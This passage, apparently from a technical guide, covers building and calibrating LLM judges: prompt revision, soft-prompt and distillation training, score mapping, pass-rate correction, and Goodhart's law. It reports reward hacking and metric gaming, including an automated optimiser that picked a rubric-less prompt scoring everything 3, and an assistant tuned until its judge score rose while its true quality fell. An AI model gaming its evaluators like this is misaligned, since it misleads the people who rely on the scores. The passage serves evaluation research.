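Rubrics overfit when a rule describes the test cases instead of the subject. Wahi suggests asking whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case. A maximum contract length passes this test if it comes from a professional standard, but not if it was guessed from three contracts that happened to fail, even if the two rules are worded identically. The rule "Answers about lumps should be under 300 words" would fit the nurse's correction perfectly but fail Wahi's test.

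### Six rounds that levelled off

Wahi also reports on a team whose judge scored 54 directories of source code from 1 to 5. After each round, the team compared the judge's scores with reference scores, studied the mismatches and revised the prompt.

| Round | Change | Exact match | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
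| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in back-end code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons written before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions achieved nothing. In the sixth round, the team kept the rubric the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. If the score comes first, the model can only justify a number it has already chosen. Wahi concludes that a model has to follow a fixed output order, even though it can ignore instructions.

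The judge matched only 23 to 25 directories in the first five rounds and 28 in the sixth, and the team ran each version once. The reference scores are a bigger problem. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and the other 39 labels came from a model calibrated to within 0.3 of the engineers' scores on average. For most of the benchmark, the table therefore measures how well one model agrees with another. If the labelling model was lenient about memory leaks in the same way as the judge, a good rule that moved the judge towards the engineers would have moved it away from the labels and looked useless.

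The same doubt applies to Wahi's example of overfitting. The team tuned the judge on the 15 directories with human scores, where it reached exact agreement on 12 (80%). On all 54 directories, the same prompt reached 51.9%. If it matched the same 12 again, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). A prompt can fit 15 cases by accident, so overfitting probably explains much of the drop, but the change from human to model-made labels may explain some of it.

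An earlier prototype had a worse failure. A second model rewrote the judge's prompt automatically, and the software kept whichever version had the lowest error. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no scores, which the software couldn't read, so it silently entered a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's erratic 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The software selected the version without a rubric, and the team discovered this only when a person inspected the result.

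A judge can get a low mean absolute error by keeping its scores near the middle, without assessing the cases at all. Testing the prompt on new cases might not have exposed this failure, because a constant 3 would be near the middle there too. Rank correlation would have exposed it at once, because a judge that gives every case the same score doesn't rank them.

### Training the judge

With thousands of corrections, a developer can train the judge. The lightest method is soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model as it is and learns an addition to its prompt. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning places extra vectors in front of them:

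$$(p_1, \ldots, p_{32}, e_1, \ldots, e_n)$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_n$ represent the ordinary text, including the rubric and the output to be judged. The 32 vectors $p_1$ to $p_{32}$ don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these vectors to bring the model's scores as close as possible to the human scores.

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained such prompts on 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots and tested them on another 1,941. Three people had rated every reply for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judges learned to predict the rounded average. Agreement with the human ratings improved on all three qualities for all four of the small open models they used. The best judge, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen, agreed with people more closely than two commercial GPT models did.

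Some of the gains look very large because the untrained judges did worse than chance. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement. One Llama model scored −0.54 on toxicity, partly because it applied the toxicity scale backwards, and reversing its scores would have brought it to 0.39. Giving the models the annotators' full guidelines also helped a lot on toxicity, raising the Qwen model from −0.40 to 0.76 with no training. The trained prompts did better still, although the headline results are slightly inflated because they use the better of two starting points for each prompt, chosen on the test data. A developer should try the full guidelines before training a prompt.

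A soft prompt can learn a standard that nobody has written down, including where people draw the line between a 3 and a 4. The Qwen judge did as well with the 32 vectors alone as with the rubric added. But nobody can read the standard in those vectors, and a developer who switches to another model should expect to train them again. The standard also depends on the training data. On ToxiGen, a collection of short statements unrelated to shopping, training still improved all four models, but the best reached 0.62 and the next best only 0.41.

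Scores alone don't show the judge why an answer was bad. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) train on the reasons as well. Each example in their data is a person's choice between two answers, with a reason of one or two sentences. The usual training method rewards the judge when its final choice matches the person's and gives every word of its reasoning the same credit, so a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason still gets the full reward.

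Self-distillation uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student compares the two answers and writes out its reasoning. The teacher then processes the same text with the human's reason added to its prompt. At each word, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's. These probabilities tend to differ most where the student names a criterion. Over many examples, the student learns to pick the criteria that people would have picked, without their reasons in its prompt.

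The resulting judges beat the usual method by 2 to 9 percentage points in categories where the difficulty is deciding what matters. For the larger of two models, accuracy on general chat rose from 74.1% to 80.5%. The usual method did better on one of the two sets of maths questions, with 87.4% against 84.2%. In maths, people already agree that the answer should be correct, so a reason adds less.

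Training on annotators' reasons causes its own kind of overfitting, in which the judge memorises the wording of a criterion. When an annotator wrote that an answer was "difficult to read", the teacher gave almost all its probability to "Readability" as the name of the next criterion, and a student trained on this learns to write that word. Hong and colleagues got better results by ignoring the 70% of positions where the reason had made the teacher most certain relative to the student. The remaining positions include some where the reason led the teacher to spread its probability across several suitable criteria. The larger model's average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.5%, and its judgments used a wider range of criteria.

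The same dataset also had overlap between its training and validation sets. After the researchers removed duplicates within the validation set, about 918 of its 1,553 comparisons were exact copies of comparisons in the training set. They removed those too. If the copies had stayed in, the judge could have scored well on them by memorizing the training set.

Explanations written by a larger model can also help. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, trained a model of 9 billion parameters to predict people's ratings of summaries. It reached a rank correlation of 0.25 when trained without explanations, compared with 0.44 for a much larger model given only instructions. When the training included the larger model's assessment of each output on each criterion, the small model reached 0.48. The benefit varies with the task. On assistant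 safety, the small model was already slightly ahead of the large one when trained without explanations. Because trained judges can fail when outputs start to differ from those they were trained on, Ghari and colleagues propose blending the small judge's scores with the large model's and using occasional human labels to adjust the blend.

To turn the nurse's correction into a training pair, someone has to write a 300-word answer for the woman and record that it is better than the 900-word one. One such pair among thousands will barely change the judge. A few hundred might, but the easiest lesson for the judge to learn from them is that shorter answers are better. It would then rank a shorter answer above the man's, and might do the same with a long answer to someone who isn't frightened. Training on the nurse's written reason could help, provided the judge learns from "frightened patient"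 as well as from "too long". If the training goes wrong, the developer can't fix the judge by editing a line of instructions, and has to collect pairs in which the longer answer was better because the patient wanted it, then train again.

### Errors that the judge can't see

A judge often can't reach the right verdict from what it is shown, but all three methods assume that it can. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When also shown the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range per square foot.

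Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest scored much higher with the documents than the most expensive did without them.

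Correcting a judge that lacks the passages may do harm. Suppose a reviewer who has read them changes the verdict on the second-floor answer from pass to fail. The judge can't learn that the answer contradicts the first passage, because it isn't given that passage. It can instead learn that replies admitting ignorance are bad, and it will then penalise an assistant for honestly saying it doesn't know when the passages don't contain the answer. The developer should give the judge the passages and leave its rubric unchanged.

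Giving a judge more material can make it less accurate. A judge of news summaries reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769 with the original article, but 0.618 when it was also given a correct summary written by a person, because it began to reject accurate sentences that the human summary left out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. In one experiment, a judge needed only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, to find 98% of the errors that it found with the full text, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

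Corrections are also better suited to fixing bad judgment than to supplying missing information. Wahi describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge had noticed the error handling and praised it as "defensive". It had all the information it needed, so a correction should be able to fix this sort of mistake, although Wahi's own rubric changes helped little. The weightlifting answer from earlier is harder to fix. A correction can teach the judge to require a warning about preeclampsia in general, but the judge can't learn from corrections that this particular woman has the condition.

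### Labels from outcomes

Corrections take people's time and go out of date when the system changes. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a method developed at Meta, replaces the human graders with outcomes that a company already records. Its judge reviews code changes written by AI agents. A change is labelled a pass if it passes its tests or engineers merge it into the product, and a fail if it fails the tests or engineers abandon it.

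Before the judge learns from a label, a second model, the teacher, looks at the outcome and everything the judge will see. If the teacher can explain the outcome from what the judge will see, it writes an explanation and keeps the label. Otherwise it abstains, and the case is dropped. Another model then studies the cases where the judge disagrees with the remaining labels and proposes edits to the judge's prompt. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, which stops the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. Performance on a separate set of cases, which the teacher never filters, determines which version of the prompt is kept.

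The team first checked the rewriting with reliable labels and no teacher. On 85 coding tasks with tests, it raised the judge's agreement with the test results from 0.36 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That judge could compare each change with one that engineers had already accepted. Without this comparison, the teacher abstained on 12 of the 13 failed changes and on none of the 72 that passed, because the failed ones looked correct and only the hidden tests showed otherwise. Two teams of engineers reviewed 25 failed changes on which the teacher had abstained, and one team called only 2 of them incorrect and the other only 3. A high abstention rate is therefore a sign that the judge needs more information, and that more corrections from people who see the same information wouldn't help.

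The team then recalibrated a working judge on 125 changes from an agent that speeds up code, labeling each change by whether it was merged or abandoned. The teacher set aside 19 of them. Agreement on 17 new changes rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, agreement fell from 0.50 with the previous judge to −0.02 with the recalibrated one. These samples are tiny, but the results fit the reason for recalibrating, which is that a judge tuned to one version of a system can be a poor judge of another.

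AutoRefine assumes that an outcome reflects the quality of the work once the teacher has removed the exceptions. But engineers also abandon changes when someone else has done the same job, and a clean-up program closes old requests. The teacher catches some of these cases, but when the researchers deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels on the speed-up agent's changes, it cut the share of wrong labels only from 24.9% to 20.4%. The teacher was much worse at catching bad work labelled as good, and kept 19 of 22 abandoned changes that the researchers had relabelled as merged. A judge trained this way could learn to approve code that looks fine and gets merged but causes trouble later.

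The outcomes also have to be independent of the judge. Meta's team began to see the earlier judge's verdicts while deciding which changes to put forward, so a low score could have led them to abandon a change, much as seeing a score shifts a reviewer's own score toward it. Shahidi and colleagues checked and found that 36 of the 43 recent changes in their main comparison dated from before the team began seeing the verdicts. Future recalibrations won't have that protection unless the team decides some changes without seeing the judge's verdicts.

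## Adjusting scores to match human scores

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and correct its scores afterwards. If nurses tend to give a 4 where the judge gives an 8, software can record every 8 as a 4. This works even with commercial judges that the developer can't retrain. People usually call this calibration, though they also use the word loosely for any adjustment of a judge towards human verdicts. Strictly, a judge is calibrated if its scores match the scores humans tend to give. This doesn't guarantee that the judge is useful, and even a judge that ranks outputs perfectly can be badly calibrated.

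### What calibration means

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the strict definition of calibration. If a judge puts the probability that an answer is correct at 0.8, about 80% of the answers with that score should be correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, outputs that the judge scores 4 should have an average human score of 4.

Suppose people have graded ten answers and found five good and five bad. One judge gives every good answer 0.9 and every bad answer 0.6. It ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, because 60% of the answers it scored 0.6 should be good, but none are. If the developer passes everything above 0.5, all ten answers pass, and the judge agrees with people on only half of them. Another judge gives all ten answers 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are good, but it can't tell good answers from bad ones.

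The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the outputs into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of good outputs, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the bin that people call good, and $\bar{s}_b$ is the judge's average score in it. The first judge has a gap of 0.6 on half the answers and 0.1 on the other half, so its ECE is 0.35. The second judge's ECE is 0.

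ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the first judge's average score is 0.75 and half the answers are good, so its ECE drops to 0.25 although no score has changed. ECE also gives the useless second judge a perfect result. Partly for these reasons, Afrin and Shihab rely more on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's score and the truth (1 for a good answer, 0 for a bad one). Lower is better, and the first judge gets 0.185 against the second judge's 0.25.

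The developer can repair the first judge by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.6 with 0. Replacing scores can't repair the second judge, because it gives only one score. A map that always turns a higher score into a higher score doesn't change the ranking, so it can correct a judge's scale but can't help the judge detect a missing warning.

### A table of replacements

The simplest maps from a judge's scores to human scores work like conversion tables. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear mapping from a judge's labels to human labels, using up to 100 labelled examples per task. The mapping treats each label as a separate yes-or-no variable, so in effect it replaces each of the judge's labels with the human label that most often went with it.

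On one medical task, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the judges chose "non-serious". Swapping the labels with the learned table raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80%, depending on the judge.

The paper's headline result is a 142% average relative improvement in agreement across 29 tasks and three judges, but most of it comes from a few tasks where agreement started very low. When rating the fluency of news summaries, Claude 3 Sonnet matched human ratings 4.5% of the time before the mapping and 79.7% afterwards, a relative improvement of 1,672%. That task and the nurse's task contribute 103 of the 116.5 percentage points in Claude's average improvement. Over the other 27 tasks, its average improvement was about 14%, and agreement fell on four of them.

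Some of the large gains may also come from the table turning nearly every label into the most common human one. On a task about the risk level of medical questions, the three judges started at 40%, 43% and 21% agreement and all finished at about 85%, which is what would happen in that case. A judge adjusted this way would often agree with people but, like the judge that always answers 0.5, would barely distinguish one item from another.

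### Matching the spread of scores

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use a method called streaming quantile matching, which replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

$F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's scores that are $j$ or lower, and $F_H^{-1}(F_J(j))$ is the human score with the same share at or below it. If 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. The software updates both shares after every new human label, so the developer can use the map while labels are still coming in.

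Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets, all with five-point scales. Streaming quantile matching ranked first overall, with a median error of 0.53 points, 31% lower than the raw scores' error. Across the methods that learn as labels arrive, stopping after 200 labels gave about the same error as using them all, and stopping after 100 raised it by about 2%. Averaged over the methods, mapping closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b, a cheaper, small open model.

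Mapping corrected the scale of the judges' scores without changing their order, so the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after mapping.

Quantile matching also ignores which human score belongs to which output. It treats the judge's scores and the human scores as two separate lists, so a judge that scored at random would end up with the same spread of scores as people. It doesn't produce strict calibration either. Outputs with a mapped score of 5 can have an average human score of 5 only if people gave every one of them a 5, which is very unlikely when the rank correlation is about 0.5. To be calibrated, a judge this weak would have to keep its scores closer to the middle.

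None of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset with a different rubric for each question. This is probably because a map takes only the score as input. In the earlier cancer example, any map that lowers the frightened woman's 8 to the nurse's 4 will do the same to an 8 for the man who asked for detail.

### Calibration within groups

Adjusting scores separately for different kinds of output can correct errors that cancel out in the overall average. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for judges that compare two answers and give their confidence that people would prefer the first. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in each of many comparisons and is right in 80% of them. It looks calibrated overall, but it may be right 90% of the time when it picks the shorter answer and 70% of the time when it picks the longer one. Its confidence is then ten points too low when it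 picks the shorter answer and ten points too high when it picks the longer one.

The paper defines bias for a group $g$ as the largest such gap in any band of confidence:

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \left|\,\bar{y}_{g,I} - \bar{s}_{g,I}\right|$$

$I$ is a band of confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8. Among the group's comparisons in that band, $\bar{y}_{g,I}$ is the share in which people prefer the first answer, and $\bar{s}_{g,I}$ is the judge's average confidence that people will prefer it. Position bias, length bias and a preference for the judge's own model family all fit this definition, with different groups for each. We check each band separately because a judge can be overconfident in one and underconfident in another.

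CallM adjusts the judge's confidence until the gaps are small in many groups at once, a property called multicalibration. It uses the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the text, so it can correct errors in groups that nobody has named. But if the representation captures neither the group nor the pattern of the judge's errors on it, the bias can remain even if the judge is perfectly calibrated overall. The developer can prevent this by specifying which comparisons belong to the group, but the guarantee is still weaker for rare groups.

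On five benchmarks, CallM reduced calibration error for both named and unnamed groups and made the judges more accurate. A single map from score to score could not have done as much, because it gives any two outputs with the same score the same adjusted score. With the cancer answers, a developer could make "patients who asked for detail" a group and correct its scores separately. Someone would still have to think of that group, or the representation would have to capture it, and people would have to label enough cases from it.

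### When mapping does harm

Mapping can also make a judge worse at ranking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built Jury-on-Demand, which picks a panel from ten AI judges for each text. They tried first adjusting each judge's scores with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The panel's rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for the completeness of summaries and rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for whether answers kept to their sources. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

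Rank correlation changed more for individual judges. On one collection of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because the map turned many of its 5s into 4s, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 0.57 to 0.41. The map can't reverse the order of two outputs, but it can give them the same score when the judge had rated one higher. For several judges, mainly the weaker ones, it gave every output in a dataset the same score. Subasic and colleagues found no change in rank correlation, but their figure is a median over many methods and datasets, so it could hide cases like these. A developer should use the raw scores to pick the best of several answers and the mapped scores for reporting.

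Mapping also needs stable human scores, and graders often disagree. Singh and colleagues measured disagreement among three annotators by dividing the range of their average scores by the mean. The result was 0.11 for whether the voice agent recorded important details correctly, but 0.77 for whether it achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. For the second measure, a correction fitted to one annotator would be wrong for another. "A scale correction cannot fix an unstable target," they write, and they recommend improving the human graders' rubric instead.

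They consider their two safety measures well suited to calibration, because the annotators were fairly consistent (0.15 and 0.20) and the judges' scores were far too low. They also report that the judges were inconsistent when the agent passed a risky request to a human, sometimes crediting it for caution and sometimes penalising it for not finishing the job. If the same behaviour can get either verdict, a mapping from judge scores to human scores can correct the average but not the score for a single conversation.

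Singh and colleagues think a simple linear correction is reasonable for the retail conversations, where the human and AI scores had correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 for the two judges. They are more doubtful about telecom, where the correlations were 0.30 and 0.59. These correlations compare average scores across ten measures, so they show whether people and judges give high scores to the same measures. But a correction for a single measure depends on whether the judge's score rises with the human score from one conversation to the next, which these correlations don't show.

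### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often need only one overall number, such as the share of a system's answers that are good. They can estimate it even if some of the judge's verdicts are wrong, as long as they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI judges.

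The formula requires the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, which is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, which is the share of bad answers that it fails. The developer estimates both from a sample that people have labelled. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate $p$ combines the good answers it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

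$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\theta$ to get the Rogan–Gladen formula:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a health assistant's answers. On the labelled sample, it passes 95% of the good answers and fails 70% of the bad ones. The true rate is then

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.50}{0.65} \approx 76.9\%$$

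Out of 1,000 answers, 769 are good and the judge passes 731 of them. It also passes 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800. The raw pass rate is therefore about three points too high. If more than about 86% of the answers were good, the same judge's pass rate would be too low, because the judge would fail more good answers than it would pass bad ones.

With a random sample of 200 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected figure a margin of error of about 6.2 points. That is a range from 71% to 83%, which includes the raw 80%. Averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the judge would give a slightly smaller margin of 5.8 points. Lee and colleagues also tested seven real judges on people's votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected figure more precise than human labels alone.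 On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

The denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Any error in the estimated rates is divided by it, so small errors become large when the judge is weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula requires a judge that does better than random guessing.

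Too few labels can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by AI models were in a catalogue. For a set of film recommendations, the estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The form the human labellers used also showed the judge's verdict. Anchoring on a judge's verdict makes the judge look more accurate than it is, so the correction is too small.

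### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, gives a more precise estimate from the same labels. Its basic version takes the judge's pass rate on all the outputs, then adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on a random labelled sample. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 200, it passes 81% and people pass 78%. The judge's rate on the sample is three points too high, so the estimate for all the answers is 77%.

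A refinement called PPI++ lets the developer decide how much weight the judge deserves. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the human pass rate in the sample, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the judge's pass rates on all the outputs and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight. For the judge that passes 95% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.72. With 200 labels, the margin of error is then 4.3 points, compared with 5.8 for human labels alone and 6.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

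Rogan–Gladen doesn't require the labelled sample to have the same share of good answers as the outputs being measured. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true share at 50% in the outputs and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled sample. The basic version of prediction-powered inference became biased, but Rogan–Gladen did not. A developer can therefore label extra bad answers to estimate specificity better, or reuse old labels after the system has improved. Both are safe only if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in the labelled sample as in the outputs.

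### After the system changes

Suppose the developer tunes the health assistant against this judge, keeping the changes that raise the assistant's score. After tuning, the judge passes 90% of the answers. It still passes 95% of the good ones, but it now fails only 20% of the bad ones, because tuning has favoured the kinds of bad answer that the judge misses.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
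| Answers the judge passes | 80% | 90% |
| Good answers it passes | 95% | 95% |
| Bad answers it fails | 70% | 20% |
| Good answers, by the old correction | 76.9% | 92.3% |
| Good answers, in truth | 76.9% | 66.7% |

With the old specificity, the correction gives (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or 92.3%. With the new specificity, it gives (0.90 + 0.20 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.20 − 1), or 66.7%. The assistant's true pass rate has fallen by ten points, but the figure corrected with the old specificity has risen by fifteen. That figure is further from the truth than the raw pass rate of 90%.

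A calibration holds for the population of outputs the developer fitted it on. Tuning changes that population even when the users, the questions and the judge stay the same.

New labels would reveal the fall, but they wouldn't make the judge useful again. Its Youden's J has dropped from 0.65 to 0.15. With 200 new labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have a margin of error of about 27 points, compared with 6.5 for the human labels alone. The developer would do better to report the human pass rate and stop using this judge.

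Reusing error rates can cause similar problems when a developer compares two systems. Fiedler tested this on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Based on the raw verdicts of two judges, Gemma was behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. After both models were corrected with one shared set of error rates, it was behind by 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded a tie. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a Youden's J of 0.09 against 0.38 for one judge and 0.18 against 0.53 for the other. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead by a factor of about three.

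Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J for each model before sharing a correction between them. A large difference in J is a clear warning, but sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On maths questions, the differences in J were small enough to be chance, and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, but the shared correction gave gaps of 8.9 and 5.7 points.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a map from judge scores to reference labels on one system. They then collect a small labelled sample from each new system and test whether the labels and the mapped scores have the same average. If the averages differ, the developer has to recalibrate or refrain from reporting a score. On nearly 5,000 chatbot prompts, the map carried over to three similar systems. For a fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, the mapped scores were 0.31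 too high on average, and the test detected the error. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels in place of people, so the experiment tests the procedure but doesn't show how well a calibration to human scores would carry over.

Every check of this kind needs new labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this by considering two populations with the same answers and the same judge scores that differ only in which answers are correct. Unlabelled data would be the same for both, so any adjustment that is right for one will be wrong for the other.

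The number of labels can be small, however. Afrin and Shihab tested 1,176 cases in which a judge moved from one task to another, for example from maths to summarising. Maps carried over from the old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler kind of map fitted to 16 labels from the new task.

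## When a measure comes apart from what it stands for

Tuning the health assistant raised its pass rate while its answers got worse. The developer had started choosing versions of the assistant by the judge's verdicts, which are only a proxy for quality, and a proxy that tracks quality well can stop doing so once people select for it.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the best-known remark on this problem at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in July 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Of the several measures of the money supply, each country tended to pick the one that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975, many of the relationships between these measures and national income had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart observed that a stable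 pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited evidence.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was restating a version by Keith Hoskin. It is too strong as a general law, because some measures remain useful after they become targets. Whether a measure remains useful depends on what kind of errors it has and how hard people optimize for it.

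### Four ways it happens

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can diverge from what it stands for. All four can affect a developer who uses the length of a health answer as a sign of its quality.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Longer answers tend to be more complete, but some are long only because they are repetitive. The longest of 100 answers is therefore likely to be both more complete and more repetitive than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

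In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Each extra paragraph may add a useful warning between 100 and 400 words, but at 3,000 words the patient may stop reading before she reaches it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the behaviour changes sharply as selection pressure increases.

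Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it track quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as its example. Informative answers are longer and better, so a model trained to predict people's preferences may learn to reward length. Optimising its score then produces longer answers that are no more informative. An instruction to write at least 600 words has the same effect, because length no longer depends on how much the assistant has to tell the patient.

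Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with goals of their own. If a hospital buys whichever assistant a particular judge scores highest, a vendor who knows this can pad its answers to suit the judge. (Current judges tend to penalise padding, as Lukassen and colleagues found, so today's vendor would do better with headings and bullet points.)

By these definitions, picking the best of several finished answers can cause regressional and extremal failures but not causal ones, because it doesn't change how the assistant writes. Training does, so a judge that is safe for choosing between answers may be unsafe as a source of reward.

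### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether optimising a proxy could ever make things worse. They compare policies, which are complete ways of behaving, such as two versions of an assistant. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$, which here means quality, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

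$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one. Ties don't count.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because ignoring one room can at most produce a tie, not reverse a ranking.

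A rubric that omits a criterion, like a proxy that ignores a room, does no harm if what it leaves out matters no more than anything it includes. But for the pregnant weightlifter, the warning about preeclampsia matters more than the advice on lighter loads and the advice on rest combined. A rubric that omits the warning will rank an answer with only that advice above one with only the warning.

Even the proxy that rewards two rooms fails once the robot can behave randomly. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten. The second is worth more to the owner (1.1 points against 1), but the proxy scores it lower (0.1 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such mixture is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is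 the same for every policy. Language models vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so in practice we should assume that any AI judge is hackable.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the definition requires only that a bad exchange exist, not that training would find it. The definition also covers harmless cases. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but nobody expects the robot to find a solution while learning to wash dishes.

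*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what worries developers. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the assistant before tuning. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below that of the base policy. The tuned health assistant fits this definition, since its share of good answers fell from 77% to 67%.

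### A tempting argument

Developers who train against a judge usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Among today's outputs, those with higher scores are better on average.
2. Selection or training will raise the score.
3. Therefore, selection or training will make the outputs better.

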